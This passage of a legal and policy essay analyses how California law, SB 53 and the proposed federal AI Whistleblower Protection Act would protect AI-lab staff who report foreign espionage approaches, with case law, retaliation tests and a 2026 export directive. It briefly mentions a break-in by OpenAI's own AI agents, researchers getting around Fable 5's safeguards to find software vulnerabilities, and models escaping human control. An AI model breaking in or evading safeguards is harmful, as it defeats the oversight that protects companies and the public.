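The company takes some risk because it has to sign before it knows who the employee is. Someone who had copied restricted files could try to use the same procedure to bargain for protection. The third step reduces much of this risk, because the terms lapse if the lawyer doesn't disclose the copying, and the company could refuse to sign if the lawyer does. In any case, the company should offer no protection for deliberately passing on secrets.

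The researcher also takes a risk, because if talks fail, the company knows that a foreign state has reached someone's family, and a company of 50 people may quickly guess whose. She would be safer if the company had already signed the model agreement with all its staff. Her lawyer could then skip the second and third steps, check that the agreement covered her, and send the report the same day.

Speed matters because the officials may come back. If they had threatened her parents, or a stranger had asked her to send a file that evening, she should report at once and bring in the lawyer afterwards. An employee whose company does classified government work may also have a duty to report such contacts promptly, and a good lawyer would ask about that first.

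## The view that only statute can make the promise hold

A lawyer would also check whether a statute already protects the report, since a company cannot disclaim a statute. Supporters of legislation see this as its decisive advantage. Merck defeated Jennifer Scott's claim with two disclaimers, and Pacific Bell ended its job-security policy by giving notice, but neither method works against a law. A statute would also protect the researcher without her having to negotiate, and the protection would survive a merger or a new chief executive.

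A legislature can also raise D, the damage from breaking the promise, further than a contract can. Courts will not enforce an agreed payment far above the employee's likely loss, but a statute can impose a fine large enough to matter to the company and can punish the manager responsible. A head of security who expects to leave next year has little reason to protect the company's reputation, but he would worry about a criminal record.

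All this depends on whether the law covers what she reports. Legislators, like companies, usually write whistleblower rules for people who have seen someone break the law or endanger the public.

### Section 1102.5 and crimes by outsiders

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers from the think tank LawAI, ranks it as the most important existing protection for staff at leading AI companies.

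As passed in 1984, the section covered only reports to the government. Since 2014 it has also covered reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, which would include a company's security team. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a nightclub worker complained about unpaid shifts to the owner, who threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and dismissed her. The California Supreme Court held that telling an employer something it already knows still counts as a disclosure, so an AI company could not escape the section by showing that the FBI had already told it what the employee reported.

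Advocate Magazine's *Protecting whistleblowers* explains that the section also protects an employee when the employer only believes that she has reported a violation or may report one. This could help someone whose manager reassigned her after hearing that she had visited the ombuds, a case the model clause would not cover.

In the researcher's case, nobody at the company has broken the law. Cal Corporate Law's *Court Extends California Whistleblower Protection To Third Party Violations* (2013) pointed out that the section does not specify who the violator must be. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), an employee of a waste company had reported possible fraud by his colleagues. The California Court of Appeal held that the section covers "unlawful activity by third parties such as contractors and employees", and revived three of his five claims.

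Contractors and colleagues have some connection with the employer, while foreign officials have none. A company could argue that *McVeigh* goes no further than its own examples, but this is weak because the section contains no such limit. Farella Braun + Martel's *California Court Approves Retaliation Protection For Private Police Report* describes a 2015 case that also counts against the argument. A dental practice dismissed an employee after she told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. The appeals court upheld her win, although the theft had nothing to do with the practice's business.

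The wrongdoer's identity is therefore unlikely to defeat the researcher's claim, but she may not be able to point to a crime.

### Attempted espionage and a polite visit

Under section 1831 of the federal criminal code, anyone who steals a trade secret knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. The same penalty applies to attempts and conspiracies. If a stranger offers an engineer $50,000 for the code of an unreleased model and says which government wants it, the engineer has good reason to think he has witnessed an attempt. A prosecutor might need more evidence, such as a payment or a transfer method, but section 1102.5 would probably protect the engineer's report because he needs only reasonable cause for his belief.

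The researcher's position is much weaker. Asking a mother what her daughter does for a living is not a crime under US law. The officials were in their own country, and the espionage statute covers conduct abroad only if the offender is American or someone acted in the United States to further the offence. The researcher could argue that the questions were the first step in a theft, but a court might answer that she feared a crime nobody had yet attempted.

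Small changes in the facts could matter a lot. If the officials had told the researcher's mother to ask her for files, and her mother had done so by phone, the researcher could more easily say that part of an attempted theft took place in California. If they had threatened the family, she might also suspect extortion.

The Google engineer whom a stranger approached at a New York gym would have a different argument. It is a federal crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the Attorney General, with exceptions for diplomats and some others. A California employee who had a similar encounter and solid grounds to think the stranger worked for a foreign state could report a suspected violation, even if the stranger had asked for nothing secret. A vague suspicion would probably not be enough.

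This gives an employee a reason to see a lawyer before reporting. The lawyer can state in the report which offence the employee suspects and why. If no offence fits the facts, the employee learns beforehand that she will have to rely on the company's promise.

Even a successful claim under section 1102.5 has limits. The employee can claim her actual losses, and Work Lawyers, a law firm's guide, also lists her legal fees and a civil penalty among the remedies, but the penalty is at most $10,000. An arbitration agreement can also send the case to a private hearing, because federal arbitration law generally overrides state laws that forbid this.

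### The public-policy claim

California's courts created a separate protection in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980). Gordon Tameny said the oil company had dismissed him after 15 years for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The California Supreme Court let him sue in tort, meaning the employer's duty came from the law, not from a promise. An at-will clause is no defence to such a claim, and the employee can seek damages for emotional distress and, in bad cases, punitive damages.

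The dismissal must violate a fundamental public policy that already exists in a constitution, statute or regulation. The policy must also benefit the public, a requirement the executive's claim in *Foley* failed to meet. A later appeals court was more generous to an employee who had told senior managers that colleagues might be embezzling and breaking antitrust law. According to the law firm Seyfarth's guide for employers, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the court reasoned that punishing a responsible report of suspected crime "seriously impairs the public interest", even if the report goes only to the employer.

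A report of attempted economic espionage fits the later case better than *Foley*, since Congress passed the espionage statute to protect the country as well as the company. But if the researcher reports the visit to her parents, she still cannot easily name the law that her dismissal would undermine. LawAI warns that employees often cannot predict whether a public-policy claim will succeed, even with a lawyer's help. A public-policy claim also concerns dismissal, so it would not normally help her if the company kept her on but took away her access.

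### SB 53's narrow protection

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has whistleblower rules for companies that train the most powerful AI models. They protect a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model or certain thefts of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The security officer who receives the researcher's report may well qualify, but the researcher probably does not unless safety or security is part of her job.

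A covered employee must also report one of two things:

- She may report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold, which requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in a listed way, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping human control.
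- She may report that the company has violated SB 53 itself. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and then follow it.

A visit to an employee's parents does not meet the catastrophic threshold. An attempt to steal a model that could help build a biological weapon might, but the employee would have to show how the company's own activities created the danger. The framework offers a more promising route. If a stranger quoted from a restricted document about a model's security, a covered employee could reasonably conclude that the company was not protecting the model as it had said it would in the framework.

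SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month and tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter. It could open the same channel at little cost to all staff who report foreign approaches, but SB 53 would not protect the additional people who used it.

### A federal bill that names foreign theft

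The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) comes closest to fitting the researcher's situation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five cosponsors, for a total of three Republicans and three Democrats. It covers current and former employees and contractors, and protects reports to federal authorities, Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else at the employer who can investigate or act on the problem.

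An employee may report an "AI security vulnerability", defined as "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology "by theft or other means". The definition expressly includes acquisition by a foreign entity. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, read it as covering weaknesses that could let foreign countries steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, which is clearly what the drafters had in mind.

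It is less clear that the bill covers a foreign approach. It does not require a theft or even an attempt, and pressure on an employee is an obvious "other means" of acquiring technology. But the report has to concern a failure or lapse, which in ordinary English means something like an unlocked door or a badly configured server. No security measure failed when two officials rang her parents' doorbell.

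She has a good answer if the officials knew something they should not have known, such as the name of the unreleased model she works on. Someone must have leaked it, and she can report the leak as a lapse. If they knew only her name and employer, they could have read both on a professional networking site.

Otherwise she could argue that the company has failed to protect staff whom foreign states can pressure through their families. A court might accept this, but the argument is dangerous for her because she would be saying that a person in her position is a security vulnerability, which is the company's reason for moving her.

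The bill also protects reports of an "AI violation", which takes two forms. The first is any violation of federal law related to AI development or use. The definition doesn't require the employer to be the violator, so attempted theft of an AI company's secrets for a foreign state should qualify. The second is a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. When she first reports the visit, the company has had no chance to respond, so the second form would help her only later, if the company ignored a serious threat and she complained again.

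She would need a reasonable belief in each case. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the requirement as good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter, because a sincere belief can still be unreasonable.

The likely coverage of each law, for an employee in California, is as follows.

| What the employee reports | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | S. 1792, if enacted |
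|---|---|---|---|
| Officials abroad ask her parents about her work | Probably not | No | Doubtful |
| The officials also name her secret project | Doubtful | Only for covered employees, if it reveals a breach of SB 53 | Probably |
| A stranger offers money for model weights | Probably | Only for covered employees, and rarely | Probably |
| A colleague copies secret files for a foreign state | Yes | Only for covered employees, if it reveals a breach of SB 53 or a catastrophic risk | Yes |

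### Remedies that the employer cannot draft away

Under S. 1792, no contract, policy or condition of employment can waive or alter the employee's rights. The company could not enforce a disclaimer like Merck's against her, or make her go to arbitration before seeking relief. She would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial.

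If the employee won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. Reinstatement is especially valuable because courts rarely order it in contract cases.

The value of double pay depends on whether it includes shares. In the earlier example, the researcher found a job after six months with the same salary but fewer shares. Suppose she wins two years after her dismissal, and the court deducts her new earnings before doubling. She gets $300,000 if lost pay means salary alone, but $3.66 million if it includes the shares that would have vested, which is more than the model clause would pay.

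In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call the case law on unvested equity thin and contested. They want Congress to add equity expressly to the definition of back pay. They also propose a fine of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $200 million, enough to outweigh almost any gain from removing one researcher.

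An employee who relies on the bill's deadlines for going to court could lose her claim. The bill allows up to six years to sue, or three from when she learns the facts. But she must first complain to the Department of Labor, under procedures borrowed from an aviation-safety law that gives employees only 90 days to complain.

### The bill's progress and its rivals

The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, and Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed it there in June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues saw as the best chance of a vote.

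The same month, two members of the House released a discussion draft of a much broader bill, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its whistleblower section copies most of S. 1792's remedies and its ban on waivers but omits security vulnerabilities. Employees could report AI-related violations of federal law and certain other matters taken from the law that protects federal employees, including substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An attempted theft would probably still qualify, but the leak of a secret project's name would be harder to fit into these categories, even though it might be the earliest sign of a coming theft.

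The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It spares laws of general application, so section 1102.5 would survive, but SB 53's whistleblower rules might not. The sponsors say the draft would turn leading state protections against retaliation into national standards (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

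In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It treats unauthorised access to a leading model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report to the government. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no protection for whistleblowers. The bill would thus make a company report a theft but give no new protection to an employee who could have warned of it beforehand. It would also bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive, but it could end up protecting reports about duties the state could no longer enforce.

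Another bill would help only some employees. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the Senate passed S. 4631 in May to protect federal contractors' staff when a federal employee orders the retaliation. The bill could help staff at an AI company with defence contracts, but it does not create a general right to report foreign approaches.

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that Democrats will take over the majority that month. S. 1792 has sponsors in both parties, so a change of majority would not necessarily end its chances.

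### Staff in the European Union

OpenAI and Anthropic also employ people in Dublin, where the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards. Organisations with at least 50 workers generally have to provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Employees cannot sign away their rights. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to justify its action.

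The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, including data protection and the security of networks and information systems. The EU's AI Act adds breaches of its own rules, which require adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models. A report that foreign agents had exploited poor security could therefore qualify, but a report that they had visited an employee's parents would not on its own. Member states may extend protection to other subjects.

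A colleague in Dublin would still be safer than the researcher, because Irish law generally requires an employer to justify dismissing someone who has worked there for a year, whether or not she has reported anything. Her employer would have to give a reason that a tribunal could examine, whereas an at-will employer in California does not initially have to give one.

### Late payment, lawful conduct and repeal

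Critics object that a statute's remedies come too late. The researcher could lose her visa long before a court ruled, and S. 1792 does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing or refusing to renew a visa petition because of a report should count as retaliation. Under their proposal, the employee could then receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. They also want courts to be able to protect her job during the case. The aviation procedure already provides some of this protection by letting the Department of Labor order reinstatement after a preliminary finding, although courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such an order.

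Sayidali and colleagues make the related criticism that the bills help only after someone has spoken. An employee who believes her confidentiality agreement forbids a report will stay silent even if no court would enforce the agreement. They want Congress to copy an SEC rule that makes it unlawful to impede a report to the SEC, including through such an agreement. But such a rule needs an agency willing to enforce it. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) says the SEC has given these cases less emphasis under the current administration, and that its awards to whistleblowers fell to $60 million in fiscal 2025. The law firm adds that employees can still bring their own retaliation claims under state law.

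Federal law gives the researcher one further protection if she goes to the authorities. Under section 1513(e) of the criminal code, anyone who deliberately retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime faces up to ten years in prison. She cannot bring the prosecution herself. The section also does not cover a report made only to her employer, which should concern a company that wants to hear such reports first.

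Statutes also tend not to protect reports of lawful conduct, which is the most serious objection in her case. Advocates reply that S. 1792 was designed to fix this by protecting warnings about dangers as well as crimes. Gitau and colleagues would strengthen it by removing its requirement that the company have failed to respond appropriately. Even then, one polite visit might not count as a "substantial and specific" danger to national security. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative harms, and early reports of foreign approaches are often speculative.

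A better solution would be for Congress to explicitly protect any good-faith report that someone who may be acting for a foreign government has made a request, offer or threat to an employee or her family. The employee would not have to identify a crime, a lapse in security or a danger to the public. None of these bills contains such a clause, and Gitau and colleagues do not propose one in their amendments.

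Finally, critics point out that legislatures can repeal the laws they pass. Advocates can fairly answer that a company cannot repeal a law on its own. Federal law also normally preserves claims that arose before a repeal. California law is less protective, because repealing a purely statutory right can end pending cases unless the legislature provides otherwise. A signed contract is safer in this respect, since the US Constitution limits a state's power to impair existing contracts.

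## Can punishment be told apart from a security decision?

A contract or statute can forbid the company from penalising the researcher because of her report, but somebody then has to work out why the company acted. Suppose she tells the security team about the visit on Monday and on Tuesday can no longer open the unreleased model she works on. A careful company might cut off her access to check whether anyone had tampered with her accounts, and to make her less useful to the people who visited her parents. A manager who wanted her gone might do the same, and the entry in the access system would look identical.

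Every view of the promise faces the problem of telling punishment apart from a security decision. Under the model clause, the company owes an employee money only if it acted because of her report. Its reputation suffers only if colleagues think her transfer was a punishment. Her lawyer has to decide whether to fight a restriction or advise her to put up with it. A statute against retaliation still leaves the company free to protect its models. Sceptics expect that nobody will be able to tell the difference, and that the company will get the benefit of the doubt.

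### How courts infer a motive

Employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone, so courts usually infer it. They look at timing, since a dismissal a week after a complaint is more suspicious than one two years later. They compare how the employer treated similar colleagues who did not complain. They also check whether the employer's explanation has changed. If the employer blamed a reorganisation in the dismissal letter and poor performance in court, a jury may conclude that neither was the real reason.

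All of this evidence is weaker in a security case. An honest company would restrict her access within hours too, so a fast restriction is weak evidence of punishment. The engineer whom a stranger approached at the gym may have kept his access, but he is a poor comparison if he has no parents within a foreign state's reach. A company of 50 may employ nobody else in her position. A security team may also have good reason to be vague at first, perhaps because the FBI has asked it to keep quiet, and a fuller explanation later can look like a change of story.

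The details of the restriction are more useful evidence. Taking away her access to model weights makes it harder for a foreign state to get them through her, but cutting her bonus does not. A precaution should also change as the company learns more. If the security team finds nothing wrong with her accounts in three weeks and she is still locked out five months later, the original reason no longer explains the restriction. The company could still cite her parents as a reason, though, because they haven't moved.

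### California's rule on mixed motives

California makes motive easier to prove for employees protected by section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. The leading case concerns Wallen Lawson, who looked after PPG paint products in Lowe's home improvement stores. Lawson said his supervisor, Clarence Moore, told him in spring 2017 to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had ordered. Lowe's would then have to sell it at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back.

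Lawson refused and sent two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but left him supervising and evaluating Lawson. Some months later, PPG dismissed Lawson on the recommendation of Moore and Moore's supervisor. PPG could also cite a lawful reason, since Lawson had often missed his sales targets and was on a performance improvement plan.

A federal trial judge applied a three-step test that courts developed for discrimination cases. The employee makes a basic case, the employer gives a lawful reason for its action, and the employee must then prove that this reason was a pretext. The judge thought Lawson had too little evidence of pretext and ruled for PPG without a trial.

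On appeal, the federal court asked the California Supreme Court which test applied. Writing for a unanimous court, Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, held that judges must instead use section 1102.6, which the legislature added in 2003 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. It has two steps:

1. The employee must show that retaliation for the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in what the employer did. The employer's other reasons can be perfectly genuine.
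2. The employer must then prove that it would have done the same anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard than more likely than not.

PPG objected that too many meritless claims would go to trial. Kruger answered that employers could still win before trial by proving they would have made the same decision anyway, and that anyone who thought the employee's burden too light should ask the legislature to change it. She did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

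At the second step, the researcher would face a difficulty that Lawson did not. PPG knew about his sales figures without his complaint, but her company knows about the visit only because she reported it. She could therefore argue that its reason for restricting her is not "independent" of the report. The company would reply that it acted because of the visit, and would have done the same if the FBI had told it. This reply has some force, because Kruger wrote that the employee must still prove retaliatory intent. But if courts accepted it without limit, a company could dismiss anyone whose report revealed a risk, which is what the researcher fears. The model clause should therefore also count a penalty based on what a report reveals as a penalty for reporting.

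### The first 90 days

Timing counts for more under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), in force since January 2024. If an employer takes a prohibited action against an employee within 90 days of her protected activity, there is a presumption in favour of her claim, which the employer must rebut with evidence. Equal Rights Advocates, a campaign group, explains that the state's Labor Commissioner previously could not pursue many claims because workers struggled to show the employer's motive.

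The legislature put the presumption in section 98.6 of the Labor Code and in the state's equal-pay law, not in section 1102.5. But section 98.6 covers conduct described in the chapter that contains section 1102.5, and the law firm LCW reads it as covering some whistleblowing under section 1102.5. So an engineer who reported an attempted theft of model weights could probably use the presumption. Employees who win their cases under section 98.6 are also entitled to reinstatement and lost wages.

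Crowell & Moring's *Amendments to California's Retaliation Law Lighten the Burden for Employees* breaks the employee's opening case into three parts: she did something the law protects, the employer acted against her, and the two are connected. The presumption supplies the connection, but it does not help the researcher with her main difficulty, which is showing that the law protects a report of a polite visit to her parents.

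The presumption also runs out quickly. If she reports on 1 March, it covers what the company does until 30 May. If she loses her post in a reorganisation four months after reporting, she has to prove that the two are connected. A patient employer could use the model clause to limit her access for 90 days and dismiss her the day after. The clause partly guards against this by requiring the company to show that it had another reason, however much time has passed.

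### Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In an internal memo, he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and senior managers. After what he described as a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. He says HR then gave him an official warning.

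OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it was not clear what information. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, although it had already published a similar timeline.

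He also says the company told him explicitly that the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI's spokesperson said that the security concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and disputed many of his other claims, according to Goldman's 2025 profile of him in *Fortune*.

Aschenbrenner warned that espionage could happen but did not report a foreign approach to himself, so his case is little evidence of how OpenAI would treat the researcher. It does show how an employer's motives can be mixed, since OpenAI may have honestly objected to the document and also resented the memo. He would have struggled under the three-step test because he admits sending the document. Under section 1102.6, a jury that believed his account of the remark could find that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him for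 the document alone.

He would have faced other obstacles in court. Weak security is not necessarily illegal, so the memo may not have disclosed a suspected violation of law. Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against someone who has breached the confidentiality of trade secrets, so the two sides would have argued over whether the document contained any. Izmailov's case might have helped to establish OpenAI's motive. If Izmailov had shared something similar and never complained to the board, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI treated all leaks severely.

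The case of the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 is different because the company's stated reason, the disputed allegation of discrimination, has nothing to do with the product. She had opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT and lost her job after a leave of absence, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. A court would have to examine both her opposition and the alleged discrimination before it could say whether the allegation was a cover for punishing her.

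In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three more safety researchers, saying they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called these reasons pretexts. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents. In a post quoted in ABC News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he wrote that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

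Safety researchers often discuss sensitive work with outsiders, so a company that wants to remove a researcher can probably find a rule they have broken. But an honest company also has to enforce such rules. To tell punishment from enforcement, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and what happened to others who shared as much.

### Two departures out of six

Staff could try to judge a company by what has happened to everyone who reported, but small numbers make this difficult. Suppose six employees report a foreign approach, two leave within a year, and 10 percent of all staff leave in an ordinary year. Without any punishment, the chance that all six would stay is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, and the chance that exactly one would leave is 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or 35 percent. Two or more would therefore leave about 11 percent of the time, so colleagues who suspect punishment may be mistaken.

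A second company has the same turnover but also forces out one in five of the employees who report. An employee who reports there has a 28 percent chance of leaving within the year (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

| Departures among six who reported | Ordinary turnover only | One in five also forced out |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53% | 14% |
| One | 35% | 33% |
| Two or more | 11% | 54% |

Two or more departures are nearly five times as likely at the second company, so seeing them should make staff more suspicious. But staff who started with a one-in-ten estimate of the chance that their employer was like the second company should now raise it to only about one in three. Seeing one departure or none is not very reassuring either, because that would happen at the second company 46 percent of the time.

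The 11 percent is probably too low, because it assumes that people leave independently, when in practice they often leave together. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's head of safety, head of ethics, chief futurist, chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer were all leaving, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). If two of the six had worked for the same departing executive, both might have followed that executive out for reasons unrelated to reporting foreign pressure.

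Six cases give the researcher far too little evidence. In the earlier example, she should report only if the chance of punishment is below one in twenty. To be 95 percent confident of that from the company's record alone, she would need to know of 59 reports in a row without punishment, which is more than a small company will ever have.

### Rules that apply whatever the motive

Since motive is so hard to prove, the company can make promises that do not depend on it. First, it can promise to keep an employee's pay, vesting and grade unchanged while her access is limited, whatever the reason for the limit. This does not weaken security, because paying her less does not protect a model. The employee in the earlier example earns $300,000 a year and $100,000 a month in shares, so the company would spend $375,000 over 90 days on someone who could not do her usual work, which gives it a good reason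 to finish its investigation.

An employee's job grade is harder to protect than her pay. She may miss a project that might have earned her a promotion, and nobody can be certain that it would have. The company can at least give her other work of similar standing and carry forward her last performance rating from before the report.

Access limits should also expire. Normally a restriction lasts until someone lifts it, and a security officer who does so may get the blame if something later goes wrong. With an expiry date, her access returns unless someone signs a statement of why it should not. The company might use this timetable:

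- The security team can limit her access immediately for 14 days without giving reasons.
- A senior officer can extend the limit to day 90, but must write down what risk remains and what would end it.
- Any further extension needs the agreement of an outside reviewer. The model clause allows no extension beyond 90 days, so the company would have to add this to it.

Reasons an officer writes down when making the decision are better evidence than reasons lawyers put together after a lawsuit begins, and they also protect an honest company. In *CA Supreme Court Clarifies Standard for Employee Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*, Bykerk and Hyde tell employers that *Lawson* makes it more important than ever to document why they dismissed someone, particularly after a complaint. But a dishonest company can document a pretext just as carefully, so someone independent has to test the reasons it gives.

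The company could therefore agree that, for a year after her report, it would not dismiss her, cut her pay or grade, or withdraw her visa sponsorship without the outside reviewer's approval. The retired judge from the model clause could be the reviewer, but would now rule before she lost anything. A year would cover the reorganisation in the fourth month, and the reviewer would check for a pretext even if she did not suspect one.

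The reviewer could ask what the company would have done if the FBI, rather than the employee, had told it about the visit. If she lost her job in a reorganisation, he could use personnel files that she would never see to check whether colleagues with similar records on the same team had kept theirs. He should also examine performance reviews, since OpenAI, for example, excludes performance management from its definition of retaliation.

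The agreement should also state how strong the company's evidence must be. *Clear and Convincing or Preponderance of the Evidence* (Robbins and Barer, 2022) points out that *Lawson* left workplace investigators unsure which standard to apply. A sensible agreement would require clear and convincing evidence for a dismissal but only reasonable grounds for a longer limit on access, because a mistaken dismissal harms the employee far more. However, no private reviewer could overrule the government, and even courts generally refuse to review its security clearance decisions.

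### The security team's objection

Security staff can object that such rules would slow them down when a threat is real. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. He remained in custody after prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The charges are unproven, but a security officer with a similar suspicion would not want to wait for a retired judge before acting.

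Under these rules, the security team could act without waiting for the reviewer, cutting off anyone's access within minutes and sending them home on full pay. The reviewer would be involved only in decisions that can wait a few days, such as dismissal. A thief might falsely report a foreign approach to gain a year's protection, but the report would draw the security team's attention to him, and he would probably lose his access the same afternoon.

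Secret evidence is harder to review. If the company's suspicion rests on an FBI tip, the officer may not be free to show it to the reviewer. A reviewer with a security clearance would help, but the FBI could still refuse to let them see it. The company might then have to keep the employee on restricted work at full pay for longer than it would like.

The rules burden the company most when the investigation finds nothing. After 90 days the officer may honestly believe that the researcher is still a greater risk than a colleague whose parents live in Ohio, and he may be right. If the reviewer disagrees, the company has to restore her access, and it will occasionally regret it. But removing her would protect the company only from people who report. A colleague whose parents had the same visit but who said nothing would keep full access throughout.

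## Can the promise survive a government customer or regulator?

An expiry date on the researcher's access limit helps her only while the company decides who may use its models. The government can take that decision away, for example if a regulator makes it a crime to give her access. An important customer can threaten to leave unless the company removes her. If the company does classified work, it must also pass some reports to officials, who may then withdraw an employee's security clearance. A company can promise only what it controls, so it should work out beforehand which parts of its promise it could still keep under each kind of pressure.

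### The June 2026 export directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its newest model to the public as Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and, for cyber defence, to a small number of trusted organisations as Mythos 5, which had fewer. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to the company said in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it.

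At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required a licence to export or transfer either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (News Times, 2026), and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered its own foreign-national employees, and Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* noted that there were many of them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users that night.

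Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The order could cut off Anthropic employees even if he did not suspect them of anything.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, noted that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also told industry for years that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. But Anthropic complied within hours while saying publicly that the government was wrong, and any company facing criminal penalties would probably do the same. A good argument that the order is unlawful therefore does little to help an employee, because she loses her access long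 before a court hears it.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, which Lutnick sent on 26 June. Under its terms, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign-national employees, or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign-national employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. According to DW, he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

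Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further commitments, including computing power for joint research and earlier government access to new models. None concerns foreign staff, so the government could cut those employees off again. Just Security warns that any AI company could face a similar order over a future model. It also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models altogether, until the industry objected.

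Suppose the researcher had worked at Anthropic and reported her parents' visitors on 11 June. A day later she would have lost access to two models. Anthropic would not have broken the model clause, because it acted on the order and not on her report. She could have seen this, since her foreign colleagues lost access too. An order that covered only one country or one team would be harder to distinguish from a punishment.

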